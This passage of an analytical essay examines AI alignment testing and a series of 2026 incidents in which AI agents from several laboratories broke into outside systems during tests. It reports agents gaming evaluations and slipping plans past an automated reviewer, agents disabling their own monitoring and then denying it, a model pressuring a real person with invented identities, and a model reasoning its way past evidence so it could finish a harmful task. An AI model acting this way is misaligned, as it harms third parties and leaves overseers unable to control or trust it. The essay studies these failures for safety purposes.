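The tests work well if alignment is fairly easy and poorly if it is very hard. A long run of failures before a pass should worry developers, because it suggests that aligned models are rare. The example also assumes that each attempt is a fresh draw. If developers adjust the training in response to the test results, m could grow with every round.

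Anthropic wants researchers to deliberately build misaligned models and see whether tests for misalignment catch them. If the tests miss one, they need improving. Catching them all is weaker evidence that the tests work, because models can be misaligned in many other ways.

The plan reduces the number of critical tries but does not remove the last one. Anthropic expects its assumptions to begin failing once AI is much better than people at reasoning, particularly about AI safety, because the AI might find ways past the tests that no person has thought of. Anthropic hopes that by then trustworthy AI systems will be doing much of the research on better methods.

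### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested a modest version of that hope. They assigned AI agents to fix ten known kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and methods that damaged the small model's general abilities did not count.

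Each problem had three to five benchmarks, standard tests that give a numerical score. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much each method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 40 percent on another would score 60. If a method made no improvement on at least one benchmark, its combined score was zero.

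| Problem | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored | 96% |
| Stating something it knows to be false | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Giving in to disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Revealing private information | 57% |
| Seeking power | 41% |
| Making claims its source does not support | 40% |
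| Hiding its uncertainty | 39% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For every problem, the agents' best method also improved the score on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always did better in open-ended conversations designed to provoke the behaviour. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

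The agents' best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. As in the egg-drop experiment, only one group could test its designs. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of repeated attempts than for the quality of the agents' ideas.

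In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This training closed 65 percent of the safety gap in about 60 hours, while Anthropic's full training of the released version closed 72 percent. Both figures cover only the same ten problems, so they do not show that the two versions were almost equally safe overall.

The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. The agents mostly resubmitted the same model, relying on random variation to raise the score. Sometimes they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past an automated reviewer. None of the reported methods came from these attempts, but the researchers caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

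The agents needed a test that could show whether a method had worked, and all ten problems had one. Chen and colleagues mention failures that are too new or rare to have a benchmark, and others that might appear only after days of work, which would make each trial slow and expensive. They propose training a model to predict new kinds of failure, and automatically turning a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a test. Both would help if someone had seen at least a hint of the problem, but they wouldn't help much with an AI that behaved well until it could win.

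The study is therefore good evidence against the view that experiments on weaker AI teach people little that is useful, but Yudkowsky says he does not hold that view. It is weak evidence about his fourth step, because the methods transferred from one harmless model to a larger harmless one, and no experiment of this kind can include a model capable of taking over.

### Is alignment looking easier?

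By early 2026 some researchers had become much more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even without further progress on alignment.

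One reason for the change is that language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and seem to pick up a good understanding of human values from it. In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever learn them. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to understand human values without sharing them, and has never thought understanding was the difficulty. The other reason is that progress has come in many small steps. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said this lets developers improve their safeguards with each model.

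Garriga-Alonso went further and rejected the first step of Yudkowsky's argument, at least for any single new model. He thinks no model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because training one costs so much, models improve slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth. This is a reasonable case against a sudden takeover by one AI. It applies less to a group of AI agents that gradually gains most of the power, which Carlsmith thought harder to avoid. Even if abilities improve smoothly, they could still cross a threshold at which deception starts to benefit the AI.

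Leike himself was more cautious, telling Transformer that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agreed that the crucial problem would be supervising AI smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, said that checking AI with other AI had worked better than he expected, but that many methods would start to break down once models were far beyond human ability. All three spoke before the incidents at AI laboratories in the summer of 2026.

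Others doubted that companies would do the necessary work even if alignment was possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that AI would have to become millions of times safer to meet the standards people apply to dangers such as nuclear reactors, and that this would not happen without regulation. Greenblatt thought the risk from misaligned AI could fall to about 7 percent if governments coordinated and invested heavily in safety. Dalrymple had estimated nearly the same risk assuming no further progress.

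## AI laboratories in 2026: incidents, disclosure and repetition

Between July and October 2026, the public learned that AI agents from four companies had broken into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. As far as anyone knows, nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, so the companies could survive these failures and learn from them.

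### Iterative deployment

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has long argued for learning this way. It releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, and improves the safeguards before releasing a stronger one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it said it wanted to learn from less powerful systems so that people would less often have only one chance to get things right. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also promises to build in safety at every step and to share what it learns.

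This approach concentrates on what happens after release, but the 2026 break-ins happened while companies were training and testing their models. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to see how dangerous it could be. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that it had not extended the safeguards on its released products to all its internal tests. When it later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, it found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Companies therefore could not rely on a good record with customers to predict how the models would behave in testing.

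### The main cases

The dates below come from the companies' own statements and from Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

| Case | Happened | Discovered | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | January, and from April | 23–24 July (January case: August) | 30 July (January case: September) |
| Google's cybersecurity tests | May | No public date | 18 September |
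| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | No public date | 24 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Around 9–13 July | 19–20 July by OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Meta's cybersecurity test | No public date | No public date | 5 August |
| Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (OpenAI and Anthropic) | From 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | By 25 September | 25 September |

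In four of the seven cases, someone other than the developer made the case public. Google confirmed its case after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, and Meta confirmed a report in *The Information*, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare case and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The portal held only aggregate statistics, and his government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

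Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, detected the attack on its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, during training. An internal team noticed this before the end of the month. The team also saw an agent exchanging messages in a way the company had not intended.

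California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI received a further warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged agents searching for security weaknesses, but that the company assumed this was part of a test and carried on.

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team removed the access it knew about, rebuilt the service and let testing resume. By 8 July agents had regained internet access, and within days about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

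The security team had fixed the outage without knowing its full cause, much as de Havilland modified the Comet to guard against fire before the second crash. The leaders of the July response did not know about the messages between agents or understand their importance, although colleagues had seen some of this activity in May. This was another of Schulman's "unknown knowns". Nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI deliberately withheld the May observations, as Convair's managers withheld the warning about the DC-10. OpenAI may also have received broader warnings. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* relays a Reuters report that staff had told the company's executives and board about weak security, including internal tools that researchers changed without rigorous checks.

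OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had used its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the result may be weak evidence of how well they would catch other kinds of behaviour.

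### One contractor, four companies

The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta all happened in tests built or run by the same contractor, a security firm called Irregular. So did a separate OpenAI case, which Irregular reported to OpenAI on 29 July. Usually, the developers believed that the test environment had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open. In the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, the developers had also told the models that there was no access.

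OpenAI (2026) says the fictional target in its incident had the same name as a real website, which the model then attacked. One of Anthropic's incidents began the same way, so the two companies may have been using the same exercise.

These cases are therefore not four independent pieces of evidence about how carefully AI companies work, just as the three meltdowns at Fukushima were not three independent accidents. But the companies still share responsibility. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that either side could have prevented the incidents by checking the internet connection beforehand or watching the tests as they ran.

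A shared contractor can also spread a correction quickly. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about the related case two days later. Google's case became public seven weeks after that, and it is not clear when Google found out.

### Which failures followed a known lesson?

When Google's model broke into three companies in May, nobody could have learned from Anthropic's January incident, because nobody had noticed it yet. The evidence was in Anthropic's stored records, but the company generally reviewed only a sample of them. Its four incidents came from seven test runs. A random check of 1 percent of all runs would have had about a 7 percent chance of including at least one of those seven (1 − 0.99⁷), and a check of 10 percent would have had about a 52 percent chance.

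OpenAI's disclosure of its part in the Hugging Face attack quickly led a competitor, Anthropic, to check its own records. Anthropic began the search two days after the disclosure, stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. By comparison, the warning from Davis-Besse had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island after 18 months.

The attack on Hugging Face happened after the lesson was known, since OpenAI staff had seen agents on the internet six weeks earlier. The Medicare incident came about three weeks after the same observation and may also have been a repeat, but OpenAI would have to show which runs were involved to confirm this. Meta's case has no public date, though Irregular said it involved the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

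The British case is harder to classify because OpenAI's disclosure applied to it only in part. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began its test four days after the disclosure. OpenAI had described agents escaping from a closed environment, whereas the institute had given its agents internet access so that they could work as a real attacker would. The disclosure was still a reason to set clearer limits. The institute named some systems as off limits but did not tell the agents what they could do on the open internet. It found 19 events in which agents went too far, two of them involving an OpenAI model. In another, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to press a real person into approving malicious software. The institute noticed the problem within three days and contained it about an hour after its alarm.

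By 20 September everyone at OpenAI must have known the lesson, and the company had spent two months strengthening its defences. A research model still gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The consequences seem to have been small this time, and OpenAI told the public within five days.

### Finding the cause

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they wrote in their reasoning that they believed it. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it had relied too heavily on the models' own account.

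The investigators restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its attack and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed what it did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

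The change of diagnosis matters because, if the models were reckless as well as misled, sealing the tests properly is not enough and developers also have to change how they train them.

Both companies suspect that impossible or badly designed tasks encourage this behaviour. In the test behind the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

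Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that tested a similar idea. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It did not misbehave to the same degree before this training. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause such behaviour, but it does not show that such rewards caused the real incidents, for which Anthropic found no single root cause.

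Newer models show signs of improvement. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two later models. The later models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. It is hard to infer from this how they would behave on real systems, which is the problem of transfer that Yudkowsky's critics and supporters disagree about.

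### Pauses and restarts

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped much of the research in which models could run code or use the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Under its new rules, if a monitor reports that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

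After the September incident, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. On 28 September it shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The model was much better at completing tasks but had acted without authorisation.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). California objects in its complaint that the pause lasted only five days. A short pause can be enough if the company uses it to find and fix the cause, and OpenAI says it set teams of agents to attack its defences and repaired the flaws they found. But outsiders could not yet confirm that the repairs were adequate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal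 systems earlier in the year, and in October they said they had not verified the company's fixes for those.

The problems continued after the restart. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents from early October in which agents doing routine programming work weakened the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then denied having done so.

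Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. In its post of 31 August, the company said it had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the correct configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed, make sure each task can be solved, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor it as it works.

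Anthropic had already tried to prevent such problems. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and found faults in more than 10 percent of the exercises. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. By its own account, this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. The company had foreseen that more capable agents would need stronger containment, but it had not applied this to evaluations, where its models were already getting out.

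### The laboratories' track record

The responses give some reason for confidence. OpenAI published a long technical report, and METR and Redwood published an independent investigation of the same attack. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records and reported finding no other cases as serious as the first four. It has also agreed to let METR examine the incidents and interview its staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays to profitable work.

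Disclosure also seems to have become faster, taking 98 days for the Medicare incident and five for the September incident, but the comparison is biased because September incidents that take months to find can't be counted yet. In October, OpenAI disclosed two incidents it rated "critical" that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed for months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Similar late discoveries could still raise the average disclosure time for the autumn.

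Most of the record also comes from the companies themselves. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and had publicly reported only 27. If that is right, the public record omitted about two-thirds of the cases. No court has tested the claim. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

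The total depends on what counts as an incident. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports far more events under investigation across the industry. Some cases are mild, such as one in Anthropic's October report, in which a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and the form went into the spam folder. Without a common definition, a company that searches thoroughly can look more dangerous than one that hardly searches.

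The record is also short, because agents capable of attacks like these are very new. Companies replace their models within months, so evidence about one model applies only partly to the next, as with Waymo's software releases. The known failures may also be the easier ones to find. Anthropic saw no attempt by its models to conceal what they had done, so its searches provide little evidence about whether it would catch a model that tried.

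Finally, companies can change their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. That commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Security Careers Help, citing *TIME*, reports that Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it both considers itself the leader in AI and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to be more open about risks and to at least match its competitors' safety efforts.

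Anthropic's reason was that it could not make such a commitment alone. This has some merit, because if one careful company stops while the others continue, the others will build the most advanced models. But a promise to pause is useful to outsiders mainly when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic dropped this one before that happened. Its pauses that summer count in its favour because no such promise required them. They lasted weeks and covered only part of its work, so they are weak evidence that it would stop for longer while its competitors continued.

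### Which step each proposal repairs

Most proposals for reducing these risks address only part of the learning loop.

| Proposal | What it would improve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring that can stop a test | Limiting the harm and noticing the failure | The model may mislead the monitor |
| Independent evaluators inside the company | Noticing failures and finding their causes | The company may limit what they see |
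| Outside audits | Checking that repairs were made and work | Systems may change after the audit |
| Compulsory incident reports | Passing lessons to other companies | Nobody can report what nobody noticed |
| Common rules for testing contractors | Applying one correction everywhere | Contractors have to follow them |

Monitoring would have helped most with Anthropic's early incidents, which went unnoticed for months. The company found that its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. But a separate monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it also accepted the model's argument that the model was in a simulation.

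Independent evaluators might have made more difference at OpenAI, where one team had seen the warning signs and another led the response. An evaluator who worked with both teams could have connected them. OpenAI has started a pilot programme that gives four outside groups, including METR, access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo Research, another of the four, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or trade secrets. These limits are understandable, but they make it easier to miss a problem that OpenAI has not thought of.

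Audits are useful for checking repairs. The DC-10's cargo door was recorded as repaired when it was not, and a company can also record a software repair as complete when it is not. It therefore matters that METR and Redwood had not checked OpenAI's repairs.

A duty to report incidents would be more useful if it included near misses. In late May, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet but had not yet attacked Hugging Face, so a rule that covered only successful break-ins might not have applied. If OpenAI had warned other companies then, Anthropic might have searched its records in June. When it did search, it found the first three incidents in a day. American nuclear operators created INPO to pass on warnings of this kind.

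Companies also need a reason to report honestly. OpenAI's spokesman complained that California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major laboratory has found. If the companies that disclose most face the most lawsuits, others may search less carefully for problems. American aviation reduces this problem by letting pilots report many of their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties, though not for accidents or crimes. A similar scheme for AI could protect a company that promptly reported a near miss, but it would not settle California's dispute with OpenAI, which is partly about records the state says the company has refused to hand over.
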